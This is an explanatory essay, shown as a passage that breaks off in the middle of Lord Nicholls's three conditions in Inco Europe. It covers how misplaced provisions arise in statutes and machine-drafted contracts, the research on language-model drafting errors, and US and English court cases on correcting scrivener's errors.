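# Catching plausible but misplaced provisions in machine-drafted legal text

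## How legal text is put together and what a misplaced provision is

A misplaced provision is a piece of legal text that is well formed on its own but has the wrong effect because of where it appears or what it refers to. A provision here is any unit of a statute or contract that has an effect, such as a section, a subsection, or a single clause. Drafters misplaced provisions long before computers, usually while moving text or amending an old law. The error matters more now that people draft contracts and bills with language models, AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These systems produce large amounts of polished legal prose, and the polish makes a misplaced provision harder to notice.

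### A tree with links across it

Statutes and contracts are organized as hierarchies. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) gives the section as the basic unit of a US federal bill and sets the levels beneath it: subsection (a), paragraph (1), subparagraph (A), clause (i), subclause (I). Larger bills group sections into higher units such as chapters and titles. Contracts use their own labels, often articles containing numbered clauses.

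Each unit takes part of its meaning from the units around it. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), which the drafters of UK government bills use, gives an example in which subsection (1) lets a person apply to the council for a permit to play music. Subsection (2) then needs only the words "An application must contain the prescribed information", because the reader already knows which application is meant. The guidance recommends this short form, which is easier to read. But if someone moves subsection (2) into a section on street trading, the sentence is still grammatical and now governs street traders. Schedules, the appendices at the end of a UK Act, also depend on position, because a Schedule belongs to whichever Part of the Act contains the section that introduces it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search software, treats this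 dependence on position as a general feature of legal texts, which form strict trees of parts within wholes.

Provisions are also linked across the tree. A cross-reference is wording in one provision that points to another, such as "under section 5(b)". A defined term is a word or phrase that the document gives a fixed meaning, so every use of it implicitly refers to the definition. The UK guidance tells drafters to make clear how far each definition reaches, with words like "in this Act" or "in this section". It warns against "In this section and the next section" because readers of the next section can easily miss the definition.

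These links are common. In the corpus behind *Bundesrecht* (2026), an open dataset of German federal law, software found references to statutory provisions in 5,705 of 6,873 laws and regulations, about five in six. For contracts, *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) describes a way to feed transactional documents to a language model in which every clause carries a list of the clauses it refers to. When the software fetches a clause, it also fetches the clauses on that list, because similar wording is a poor guide to which clauses are linked.

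Amendments add a complication because the new text and the instruction that places it end up in different documents. An amending instruction is the part of a bill that specifies a change to existing law, such as "in section 5, insert after paragraph (2)". US drafters put the new text in quotation marks and call the two kinds of material "inside the quotes" and "outside the quotes". Once the bill becomes law, the text inside the quotes becomes part of the old statute. As the House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains, "this Act" inside the quotes therefore means the old statute, "section 5" means the old statute's section 5, and the old statute's definitions and enforcement rules apply to the new words. Outside the quotes, the same two phrases refer to the bill.

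Large sums can depend on one such phrase. In *Koons Buick v. Nigh*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case whose opinion is on FindLaw, the phrase was "under this subparagraph". The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 let a borrower recover twice the finance charge from a lender who failed to disclose required information, but liability "under this paragraph" could not fall below $100 or exceed $1,000. In 1974 Congress moved the rule from paragraph (1) to subparagraph (2)(A) and changed "paragraph" to "subparagraph" to match. If the drafters had kept the old word, the sentence would have looked fine, but the limits would have applied to all of paragraph (2), including a new rule for class actions in (2)(B).

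Later amendments added text around the cap, and by 1995 subparagraph (A) had three clauses: (i) for ordinary loans, (ii) for consumer leases and (iii), the newest, for certain loans secured on property, with its own limits of $200 and $2,000. The $1,000 cap was at the end of (ii), which put it in the middle of the list. Bradley Nigh, who had tried to buy a used truck and found a $965 charge for a car alarm he never asked for, sued the dealer. A federal appeals court read the cap as part of (ii) alone and let him keep $24,192.80. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that Congress ordinarily uses "subparagraph" for a unit labeled with a capital letter, so the cap covered all of (A). Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought that an ordinary reader would have read the text the other way.

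### The kinds of misplacement

A provision can go wrong in its own position or in what it points to. There are five kinds worth separating (the examples are invented):

- Wrong place in the hierarchy: a right to a refund, meant for every customer, stands as paragraph (c) of a section on business customers.
- Wrong target of an amendment: a bill adds an exemption for charities to section 15, on record-keeping, when the fees are in section 51.
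- Wrong cross-reference: "The tenant may end the lease under clause 8.2", where 8.2 is the landlord's right and the tenant's is in 8.3.
- Wrong defined term: a penalty falls on each "Distributor", which the contract defines to include resellers, though the parties had only the "Dealer" in mind.
- Wrong scope words: a definition that should hold throughout an Act opens with "In this section".

The boundaries between these are not sharp, since a drafter could often fix a sentence in the wrong article either by moving it or by changing its scope words.

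Other taxonomies classify flaws differently. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted flaws in real contracts to test language models and sorted them into ambiguity, omission, misaligned terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Most misplaced provisions would fall under structural flaws, which cover hierarchy and cross-references, or under misaligned terminology. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, defines a "cross-section defect" as a contradiction between two distant sections, neither of which is wrong alone. For example, an uncapped exception in one section may defeat a cap on an indemnity in another. Misplacement can produce such a contradiction, but it can also leave a consistent document that makes a different deal, and a reviewer looking for contradictions would not catch that.

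Some defects resemble misplaced provisions but need a different remedy. A reader who knows nothing about the deal can spot and correct a typing slip ("the Supplire"). Looking up an invented citation exposes it, because the case or section does not exist, whereas a wrong cross-reference leads to a real provision. Ambiguity, where a provision has more than one tenable reading, is also a different defect, because a misplaced provision may have a single clear reading that nobody wanted.

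Misplaced provisions can be hard to distinguish from bad policy. A provision that does what its makers intended is not misplaced, however unwise it is, and the wording may not show the difference. For example, two companies might agree to cap liability for leaks and leave everything else uncapped, but the same contract could result if a general cap ended up in the confidentiality terms by accident. To tell which happened, a reader needs evidence from outside the provision, such as the instructions to the drafter, an earlier draft or the agreed summary of terms. Lawyers use "scrivener's error" for a mistake in writing a text down, as opposed to a mistake about what the text should achieve. Most misplaced provisions are scrivener's errors, but a court has to be persuaded that a particular provision is one.

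### A cap in the wrong article

Take an invented agreement under which a Supplier sells goods to a Buyer. Article 9 is headed Confidentiality, and its clause 9.3 obliges the Supplier to make good any loss that the Buyer suffers if the Supplier leaks the Buyer's confidential information. Article 12 is headed Liability, and its clause 12.1 obliges the Supplier to make good any loss from defective goods. The parties have agreed to cap liability for defective goods and to leave liability for leaks unlimited. A language model drafts the cap:

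> The Supplier's total liability under this Article shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding twelve months.

The sentence belongs in Article 12. It lands in Article 9, as clause 9.4, and Article 12 goes without a cap.

Suppose the Buyer has paid £400,000 in fees over the twelve months, the Supplier can pay what it owes, and no outside rule of law affects the cap. If the sentence is in Article 12, "this Article" means Article 12. A £3 million loss from defective goods then costs the Supplier £400,000, and the Buyer bears the other £2.6 million. A £3 million loss from a leak arises under Article 9, which the cap does not cover, so the Supplier pays all of it. If the sentence is in clause 9.4 instead, "this Article" means Article 9, so the Supplier pays all of the loss from defective goods but only £400,000 of the loss from the leak.

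| £3 million loss from | Cap in Article 12, as intended | Cap in clause 9.4, as written |
|---|---|---|
| Defective goods | Supplier £400,000, Buyer £2.6 million | Supplier £3 million, Buyer nothing |
| A leak | Supplier £3 million, Buyer nothing | Supplier £400,000, Buyer £2.6 million |

The order of the accidents determines which side has reason to complain. If both happened within the year, the Supplier would pay £3.4 million under either version, so checking its total exposure would reveal nothing unusual.

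Read alone, Clause 9.4 is hard to fault. Its grammar is sound, "Supplier" is the right party, "this Article" refers to an article that exists, and anyone with the invoices can work out the sum. But replacing "this Article" with "this Agreement" would produce a third deal, in which the cap covered both kinds of loss and the Buyer bore £2.6 million wherever the clause was placed.

### How a language model arrives at a clause

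A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its input at each step is the user's instructions, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has already written. It computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses common sampling settings. A temperature of 0.7 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a cut-off keeps only the 20 most likely, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability.

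Suppose the model has written "The Supplier's total liability under this" in clause 9.4. It might give "Agreement" a probability of 0.6, "Article" 0.3 and "clause" 0.1 (these figures are made up). Any of the three makes a good sentence. With "Agreement", the clause caps both kinds of loss. With "Article", it caps only leaks, and with "clause" it caps nothing, since clause 9.4 creates no liability of its own. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probabilities even out. Here it is about 1.3 bits.

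Position enters this calculation only as part of the text so far. A model with the heading "Article 9: Confidentiality" in its input can take account of it, and often will, but no separate step tests whether a sentence is in the right place. When clause 9.3 ends, the model in effect estimates what tends to follow a promise to pay for leaks, and a cap on that promise is an ordinary continuation. Whether these parties agreed to a cap affects the outcome only if the instructions mention it and the calculation gives it enough weight.

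The order of writing can also cause errors. A model writes from front to back, so when it refers to "clause 12.4" in Article 3, it has not yet written that clause. If it later adds an extra clause earlier in Article 12, the reference will point to the wrong provision. When a model drafts an amending bill, its input may not include the existing statute that determines what "this Act" means. Newer systems reduce these risks by planning before they write and, when they work as agents, by using software tools to search and revise a draft. Someone still has to compare the draft with what the parties or the legislature wanted, and the model can do that only if it has the relevant document. All of this is inferred from how models generate text. It explains how a sentence can be both fluent and misplaced, but not how often that happens.

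### What researchers have measured

It is harder to measure how often models misplace provisions in complete contracts or statutes than how often they contradict themselves, and research on long documents has mostly counted contradictions. The most detailed counts come from fiction. Li and colleagues had models write stories from 2,000 prompts, mostly aiming for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to find contradictions, such as a patient whose name differs between the file and the identity card. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had the lowest rate, at 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or roughly one contradiction in every eleven stories. The weakest systems made more than three per 10,000 words. Each model's errors rose roughly in line with story length. Contradictions of date or geography appeared about 30% of the story's length away from the passage that established the fact, so a reader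 checking one page at a time would have missed them.

The same researchers found that entropy in two open models was 12% and 19% higher in the erroneous passages than in the text as a whole, and they suggest using it as a warning signal. That may work for a slip in a story, where the model's probability is split between two versions of a fact. It is less clear that it would work for clause 9.4, which a model could write with high confidence in a place where such clauses are common.

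Their counts may well be too low, because the checking model found only 550 of the 1,000 errors they planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found 171. But the writing models date from 2025, and the stronger ones that have replaced them may make fewer errors.

*ConWriter* (2026), which tests a way of tracking a story's state while the model writes, reports that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. This is partly because a handful of errors was spread over many more words, and the comparison used a limited set of stories. For a contract, the total number of errors matters more than the rate, since one wrong cap is enough to cause a problem.

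Contracts and bills also go through rounds of editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real working documents from 52 professional fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back in date order, so each entry should return to its original place. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was half. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing flagged them. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. These figures come from repeated editing by early-2026 models with distracting documents in the input, so they don't give the error rate for a first draft of a contract today.

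The evidence from analytical reports is qualitative. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) examined model-written research reports that kept losing in comparisons with others and found "locally plausible claims that cannot jointly hold at the document level". It gives examples but no rate. People apparently find such inconsistency hard to see too, since the human judges' agreement on whether a report was internally consistent reached only 0.42, against 0.68 to 0.78 for the seven other qualities they assessed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

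Two studies had models translate existing legal text into formal rules that a computer can run. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), one provision allowed a complaint to be closed only with the customer's consent or after compliance with certain other clauses. The models wrote a suitable condition for "clause 8.2.1(c) complied" but never connected it to their own versions of those clauses, so the condition could not come true and the rule had no effect. A more careful prompting method did not fix this. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), which covers Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists "unstable allocation of content across main rules and sub-rules" among the recurring faults. This is the nearest thing to a direct observation of models putting content at the wrong level of a hierarchy,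 but it comes from translation rather than drafting, and the paper does not count how often it happened.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) evaluates contract clauses drafted by models, one at a time, in 22 categories. One of its nine criteria is architectural coherence, but grading a clause on its own cannot show where it would end up in a finished agreement. Applying these results to misplaced caps in real contracts is therefore an inference. It is fairly strong for cross-references, because in the translation study models broke the link outright, and weaker for a clause like 9.4, whose only fault is its number.

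## The American banking law with quotation marks in the wrong place

Clause 9.4 is invented, but in 1916 the US Congress enacted a real provision with the same kind of fault. It let national banks in small towns sell insurance. Misplaced quotation marks seemed to put it in a statute on bank debts, so when Congress rewrote that statute in 1918, the insurance power seemed to disappear. The doubt lasted until 1993, when the US Supreme Court unanimously decided in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* to read the 1916 Act as if the marks stood elsewhere.

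### An insurance power among the bank debts

The statute on debts was section 5202 of the Revised Statutes, the compilation of federal law that Congress enacted in 1874. It barred a national bank, a private commercial bank with a federal charter, from owing more than its paid-in capital, with four exceptions such as customers' deposits. In 1913 the Federal Reserve Act created the Federal Reserve banks and listed their powers in section 13. In the middle of that section, the drafters also amended section 5202 by restating the whole debt rule, without quotation marks, and adding a fifth exception for liabilities under the new Act.

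Three years later Congress revised several parts of the Federal Reserve Act, including section 13, and this time the drafters used quotation marks. They put each amending instruction outside the quotes and the new text inside, as modern bills do. The relevant part of the Act is below, first as printed and then as the Supreme Court eventually read it.

| Passage, in order | As printed | As the Court read it |
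|---|---|---|
| "section thirteen be, and is hereby, amended" | Instruction | Instruction |
| Powers of Federal Reserve banks | New text of section 13 | New text of section 13 |
| "Section fifty-two hundred and two … is hereby amended" | Instruction | Old words, repeated inside section 13 |
| Debt limit and its five exceptions | New text of section 5202 | Old words, repeated inside section 13 |
| Rules on discounting bills | New text of section 5202 | New text of section 13 |
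| Power to sell insurance | New text of section 5202 | New text of section 13 |
| Rules on foreign drafts | New text of section 5202 | New text of section 13 |
| "subsection (e) of section fourteen" | Instruction | Instruction |

At first the difference had no consequences, because the insurance power was law under either reading. In April 1918, the War Finance Corporation Act amended section 5202 "so as to read as follows" and set out only the debt limit, with a sixth exception. An instruction in that form replaces the entire section, so if the insurance power had been in section 5202, Congress had repealed it without mentioning insurance.

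For decades the official publications did not reflect this. The first United States Code, the subject-by-subject compilation of federal statutes, appeared in 1926 and included the power as section 92 of Title 12, as did the next three editions. The 1952 edition left section 92 out, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918, and the Court could not discover why the compilers had removed it. The omission did not settle whether Congress had repealed the section, because Congress had never enacted Title 12 itself as law. For such titles the Code is only "prima facie" evidence of the law, and the authoritative text is the Statutes at Large, which prints each Act as Congress passed it.

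A House committee heard conflicting testimony about section 92 in 1957 and took no action. Some years later congressional staff concluded that Congress really had repealed the section, and no one in Congress tried to re-enact it. Yet Congress amended it in 1982, thirty years after it had dropped out of the Code, and in 1987 imposed a one-year moratorium on activities under it. The two main banking regulators treated it as law throughout, and several courts, including the Supreme Court, had assumed it was in force.

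### How the question reached the courts

The dispute that finally tested it began over where a bank could sell insurance. United States National Bank of Oregon, based in Portland, had a branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. It asked the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, for permission to sell insurance from that branch to customers anywhere in the country. The Comptroller agreed in 1986, reading section 92 to limit where the bank's office was but not where its customers lived. Trade associations of insurance agents sued, arguing that the section allowed sales only to people in the town.

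The agents did not argue that Congress had repealed section 92. The trial judge noted in passing that Congress had apparently repealed it by accident, but assumed it was in force, as everyone else had, and upheld the Comptroller. On appeal, the judges of the D.C. Circuit raised the question themselves. They told the lawyers to be ready to discuss it, and after the agents' lawyer declined to argue it, they ordered further briefs. The agents' brief asked for a ruling on the question but took no side. The court held that Congress had repealed section 92 in 1918 and ruled for the agents. Judge Silberman dissented because he thought the question was not properly before the court.

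By then the decision conflicted with one from the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, and the Supreme Court took the case. It first held that the D.C. Circuit had been free to raise the point, since an agreement between two parties cannot make a court apply a law that does not exist.

### The evidence against the punctuation

Justice Souter, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that a reader who followed the punctuation would put the insurance power in section 5202. He then examined the rest of the 1916 Act.

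Souter began with the Act's structure. The Act opens by announcing amendments to the Federal Reserve Act and contains what look like seven amending instructions. Six identify a section of the Federal Reserve Act by number alone, and only the instruction on section 5202 names another law, the Revised Statutes. Congress was free to amend the Revised Statutes partway through, but a drafter returning to the Federal Reserve Act would be expected to name it again, with something like "section fourteen of the Federal Reserve Act". The next instruction refers only to "section fourteen". The Act's title supported the same reading, since it mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act at a time when titles typically listed every law that an Act revised. Souter gave the title less weight because nobody had surveyed how many exceptions there were.

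The insurance agents reasonably asked why the 1916 Act included a sentence stating that section 5202 was amended if the Act did not amend it. The Court found the answer in the 1913 Act, where the same sentence appeared at the same point in section 13. The 1916 drafters were replacing all of section 13, so they had to repeat every part they wanted to keep, and leaving out the old debt rule might have looked like a repeal. The debt rule also follows its instruction on the same line, as it had in 1913, whereas new text elsewhere in the 1916 Act starts on a fresh line after its instruction.

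The Court's decisive evidence was the phrase "this Act". The paragraph just before the insurance power deals with Federal Reserve banks buying and discounting bills, and covers acceptances "authorized by this Act". The Federal Reserve Act authorized them, so the phrase fits if the paragraph belongs to that Act. The usual convention for reading "this Act" inside quotation marks gives the same result. The agents answered that "this Act" might refer back to the words "the Federal reserve Act" a few lines earlier, in the fifth exception. The Court called that arguable but rejected it, because other uses of "this Act" in the 1916 statute had no such words nearby, and the phrase should have the same meaning throughout.

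Subject matter confirmed the result for the paragraphs on either side of the insurance power. Rules for Federal Reserve banks, which are public bodies, did not belong in a section on the debts of private banks. Souter admitted that Congress could sensibly have put the insurance power in either law, so subject matter did not settle its location. He reasoned that it had to be in the same law as its neighbors, because neither the words nor the quotation marks separated it from them. All the evidence for its location therefore came from other provisions. A careful reader who saw only the insurance paragraph would have found nothing wrong with it, and the same is true of clause 9.4.

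The Court did not follow the quotation marks because it treated punctuation as one piece of evidence about meaning, to be weighed with the words, the structure and the subject. Souter made clear that punctuation usually settles the matter, but here a single mistake could explain where the marks were placed. Someone adding quotation marks to a long restatement could easily have taken the old sentence about section 5202 for an operative instruction, because it looked like all the others. The opposite reading requires several oddities at once: the text turns to another law and returns without any indication, the title omits one of the amended laws, and rules for public banks appear in the middle of a debt limit for private ones. Souter called the placement of the marks "a simple scrivener's error" and blamed it on someone who did not know the law's purpose or plan. He cited an 1882 decision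 under which courts may "disregard the punctuation, or repunctuate, if need be".

The Court read the Act as if the closing quotation marks before the sentence on section 5202 were absent and the opening marks after that sentence came before it. This made the sentence part of the quoted text rather than an instruction, without changing any words. Since the 1918 law had not amended section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act, section 92 had been in force all along.

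The opinion is a less simple model than this outcome suggests. Souter described the meaning as "clear beyond question", but the D.C. Circuit had read the same text and reached the opposite result. He also conceded in a footnote that it would not have been absurd for Congress to amend section 5202 in the middle of the 1916 Act, but argued that another reading was much better. Evidently, an error that is clear after twenty pages of argument may not be obvious at first sight. The Court also did not use the legislative history or the regulators' long reliance on section 92, holding that it did not need them. The case therefore leaves open how much either would count where the text is less helpful.

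Five weeks later, on July 16, 1993, the appeals court finally answered the agents' question. According to American Banker's *Expect more courtroom dueling on banks insurance powers*, the court found no sign that Congress had meant to restrict where the customers lived and upheld the Comptroller.

### An error that must be "absolutely clear"

According to Doerfler's *The Scrivener's Error* (2016), American lawyers widely accept that courts may correct a legislature's drafting mistake only if the mistake is "absolutely clear". The wording comes from Justice Antonin Scalia, who required in a 1994 dissent that "the meaning genuinely intended but inadequately expressed" be absolutely clear (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Overcoming Objections to Honest Originalism*). A judge has to be sure both that something went wrong and what the legislature meant to write, though lawyers often state these as a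 single requirement.

Some drafting errors are easy to miss. Ohlendorf (2011), in *Textualism and the Problem of Scrivener's Error*, opens with an Ohio law of 1876 in which the word "officers" made sense only as "offices". A memorandum from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedures, lists errors that courts have noticed. One is a cross-reference to section 927 of the bankruptcy statute, when section 928 mentions special revenues. The parties and the lower court agreed that it looked like a scrivener's error. Another is an immigration provision under which the Secretary of Homeland Security acts in "the Attorney General's discretion", apparently because a 2006 amendment changed the official's title in one place but not the other.

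Courts still rely on the banking case to correct errors like this. In *United States v. Parino-Ramcharan*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces used it to disregard a scrivener's error in a statute affecting its own jurisdiction. The rule is harder to apply in two better-known Supreme Court cases.

### Lamie: a certain error with two possible repairs

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004) was about who may collect fees from a bankruptcy estate. Until 1994, section 330(a) of the Bankruptcy Code let a court award payment "to a trustee, to an examiner, to a professional person" hired under section 327, "or to the debtor's attorney". A second passage described the payment as compensation for services by "such trustee, examiner, professional person, or attorney". That year Congress deleted "or to the debtor's attorney" from the first list but left "attorney"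 in the second.

The result was visibly defective, because the first list now had no "or" before its last item and the second still ended with an attorney whom the first no longer mentioned. John Lamie was a lawyer whose client had gone into chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the debtor's property to pay creditors. He asked for fees from the estate. Quimbee's *Lamie v. United States Trustee*, a summary for law students, describes his argument that Congress had accidentally either dropped the debtor's attorney from the first list or kept "attorney" in the second.

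But two different mistakes explain the missing "or" equally well. If the deletion was the mistake, a court should restore the missing words and Lamie gets paid, but if the leftover word was the mistake, a court should ignore it and he does not. The case therefore met the first half of Scalia's test but not the second, because nearly everyone could see a mistake but nobody could be certain which one it was. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion enforced the list as it stood. The estate could pay a debtor's attorney only if he was hired under section 327, and Lamie had not been. This reading left the statute awkward but workable, because a debtor could still pay a lawyer before filing.

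In *Lamie*, Kennedy accepted that the drafting was poor but would not add back words that Congress had taken out. Doing so would have restored a right to payment that Congress had apparently just removed. The repair in the banking case, by contrast, moved two sets of quotation marks and explained every oddity in the text.

Justice Stevens, in his concurrence in *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), agreed with the result but was uneasy about the method. He noted that a leading bankruptcy treatise considered the 1994 change an unintended error. He thought judges should look into the legislative history when there is a "plausible basis" for suspecting that a scrivener's error caused a significant change in the law. This is a lower bar than "absolutely clear", but meeting it only calls for a closer look.

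### King: a phrase without a second cross-reference

The stakes were far larger in *King v. Burwell*, which the Court decided in 2015. One section of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required each state to set up an "Exchange", a marketplace for health insurance, and another required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" if a state did not. According to the Court's official syllabus, reprinted in Justia's *King v. Burwell* (2015), section 36B of the tax code gave tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State", and cross-referenced the section on state exchanges but not the one on federal exchanges.

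Only 16 states and the District of Columbia had their own exchanges. Four Virginians who did not want to buy insurance argued that residents of the other 34 states could not receive credits. A ruling in their favor would have cut off five or six million people.

The Court ruled against them, six to three. Dorf (2015), in *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"*, explains Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning. Read alone, the phrase most naturally covers only state exchanges. But the sections of a statute should be read together, and the other sections and the design of the Act make the phrase ambiguous. The judges could then choose the meaning that fits the Act as a whole.

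The syllabus gives the evidence for ambiguity. The words "such Exchange" suggest that federal and state exchanges are the same. Every exchange, including the federal ones, must also run outreach programs that publicize the tax credits, which would be odd where no credits existed. To choose between the meanings, the Court looked at the consequences. The Act made insurers accept sick customers at ordinary prices, required most people to hold insurance, and subsidized those who could not afford it. Without the credits, many people would also fall outside the insurance requirement, because it exempts anyone for whom insurance costs more than eight percent of income. Healthy people would then wait until they fell ill to buy insurance, premiums would rise, and insurers would leave. Congress could hardly have meant to cause that in 34 states.

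Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the matter simple. Ballotpedia's *King v. Burwell* quotes his observation that the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who sets up the federal exchanges, "is not a State".

In *King v. Burwell*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the disputed phrase could already bear the wider meaning, so the majority had no scrivener's error to correct, even though inserting one more cross-reference would have solved the problem. The opinion did call the Act a product of "inartful drafting" and mention that it has three different sections numbered 1563. Had the Court treated the phrase as a mistake, it would have had to apply the "absolutely clear" test. That test would have been hard to pass because the phrase is grammatical and meaningful, and the challengers offered a reason why Congress might have chosen it, which was to push states into building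 their own exchanges. The Court conceded that their plain-meaning arguments were "strong".

### Doerfler's objection and the reply to it

Ryan Doerfler sees *King* as evidence that the rule is wrong. Defenders of the strict test usually argue that a court rewrites the law when it "corrects" something that was not a mistake. Doerfler accepts this but points out that a court also misreads the law when it leaves a real mistake in place. The rule protects only against the first kind of error, a false positive, and not the second, a false negative. Judges who follow it will therefore systematically miss mistakes and misread statutes more often than necessary.

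The point has a simple arithmetic form, though the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose a judge thinks a suspected error is real with probability $p$. Let $F$ be the harm of a false correction and $M$ the harm of a missed one. Correcting does less expected harm than refusing when $(1-p)F < pM$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a false correction and a missed one are equally harmful, the judge should correct whenever an error is more likely than not. A judge who insists on 95% certainty is acting as if a false correction were 19 times as harmful as a missed one. In 100 disputes where each suspected error has an 80% chance of being real, that judge corrects none and misreads about 80 statutes, while a judge who corrected them all would misread about 20.

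Doerfler regards the phrase in *King* as a likely error but not an absolutely clear one. In his view, opponents of the Act exploited the gap between a likely error and a clear one and nearly brought down the whole scheme, failing only because six justices accepted an implausible argument about the text. Dorf, who found the majority's reasoning persuasive, would not agree that the argument was implausible. But if Doerfler is right, the judges departed from the words despite the strict rule and called the result an interpretation.

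One objection is that judges have to estimate $p$ themselves, often for laws on which they have views, and a judge who dislikes a statute's effect will find it easier to believe that the effect was an accident. A false correction also does harm beyond the one case, because it encourages later litigants to describe inconvenient wording as a slip, so $F$ is larger than it looks. Odd wording is also sometimes part of a legislative compromise, and a judge who corrects it takes away something that one side bargained for.

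These are good reasons for some asymmetry, but they don't obviously justify 19 to 1. The incentive argument also counts against a strict rule, because such a rule rewards litigants who look for slips to exploit, which is Doerfler's complaint about *King*. A looser rule would still have left *Lamie* hard, because the judges would have had to weigh two rival mistakes with little guidance from the text. A lower threshold helps most when there is one plausible error and one plausible repair.

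Textualists hold that judges should enforce the enacted words and not the legislature's unstated purposes, so any version of the rule is especially hard for them to justify. Gold (2006), in *Absurd results, scrivener's errors, and statutory interpretation*, notes that people often consider the doctrine inconsistent with textualism because it lets courts evade clear text. Many textualists also refuse to consult legislative history or to set a text aside because its result is absurd, which are the first two methods other judges would use. Ohlendorf argues that the problem involves the basic difference between textualists and judges who look for intention, and he tries to build a version of the doctrine that textualists can accept. The Law & Liberty essay, which defends originalism on the ground that it is just reading, does not commit to a particular form of the doctrine but describes its approach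 as entirely consistent with robust ones.

*National Bank of Oregon* is the easiest case for a textualist to accept, because all of the Court's evidence came from enacted text. Its reliance on that evidence also makes it hard to extend. The Court could compare the 1916 text with an earlier version, and it could point to revealing uses of "this Act" and neighboring provisions that plainly belonged elsewhere. A short amendment that put one sentence in the wrong section might provide none of that evidence.

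### A recent dispute over a repeated slip

Judges still disagree about what makes an error evident. On November 12, 2025, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, decided *Canatex Completion Solutions, Inc. v. Wellmatics, LLC*, a case about a patent on well equipment. The test for correcting errors in patents is closely related to the one for statutes. A court may correct an obvious clerical mistake in a patent if the correction is evident and the patent allows no other reasonable interpretation (Kottmeier, 2026).

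The patent described a device in two parts. Its claims, the sentences that define what the owner can stop others from making, mentioned "the connection profile of the second part", but nothing earlier had said that the second part had a connection profile. Canatex said that "second" was a slip for "first". The trial judge disagreed and held the claims invalid. Schwabe's *Canatex Completion Solutions, Inc* reports that the phrase kept recurring, and that the judge took the "pervasiveness of the error" as a sign that the wording was deliberate. Perhaps the drafter had once planned to give the second part its own profile, in which case the mistaken word was "the", not "second". The National Law Review reports that the judge also held Canatex's failure to ask the patent office for a correction against it.

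The Federal Circuit reversed, though it called the standards for judicial correction "very demanding". The trial judge's doubt resembled the one in *Lamie*, since there were two possible mistakes with different repairs, but here the rest of the patent ruled one of them out. The court did not accept that a repeated mistake must be deliberate. People copy their own phrases, and a language model can repeat a wrong term consistently throughout a document.

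## Two English cases: a lost right of appeal and a land price formula

When an English court finds an obvious drafting mistake, it can read the text as if the mistake had been corrected. Lawyers call this correction by interpretation, because the document itself does not change. The US Supreme Court did much the same with the 1916 quotation marks, but left every word in place. English judges have gone further, reading eleven extra words into a statute in 2000 and rearranging a price formula in 2009.

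### An amendment that abolished appeals

In *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether a right of appeal still existed. Inco had sued several companies over nickel lost in transit. One of them, Steinweg, asked the High Court to halt the lawsuit under section 9 of the Arbitration Act 1996, relying on an agreement to arbitrate disputes in the Netherlands. The judge refused because he thought the agreement was void or inoperative, and he also refused permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal gave permission and halted the lawsuit. Inco then argued that the Court of Appeal had no power to hear the case.

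The argument came from section 18(1)(g) of what is now the Senior Courts Act 1981, part of a list of decisions that nobody can appeal. As first enacted, paragraph (g) ruled out appeals from High Court decisions under two named sections of the Arbitration Act 1979, "except as provided by" that Act. Those sections already limited appeals, so paragraph (g) merely repeated the limits in a convenient place.

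The 1996 Act repealed the 1979 Act, so paragraph (g) had to refer to the new Act. Schedule 3 to the 1996 Act has 62 paragraphs of consequential amendments, which adjust other statutes to fit a new law. Paragraph 37(2) replaced (g) with a version that ruled out appeals from "any decision of the High Court" under Part I of the 1996 Act, unless Part I itself provided otherwise.

The drafter had replaced a reference to two named sections with one to a whole Part, and many sections in that Part, including section 9, do not mention appeals. For a decision under one of those sections, Part I "provided" nothing, so the exception did not apply and appeals were banned. Read literally, the paragraph oddly kept a restricted appeal under sections that restricted appeals but allowed no appeal under sections that did not mention them. Lord Nicholls, who gave the only full opinion, accepted that Inco's argument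 was "unanswerable" on a literal reading of the paragraph in isolation.

### Lord Nicholls's three conditions

Nicholls held that judges may add, omit or substitute words to correct an obvious drafting error. But they must first be "abundantly sure" of three things:

1. The purpose of the provision. The old paragraph (g) had copied the 1979 Act's limits on appeals into the general list. The new one was there to do the same for the 1996 Act.
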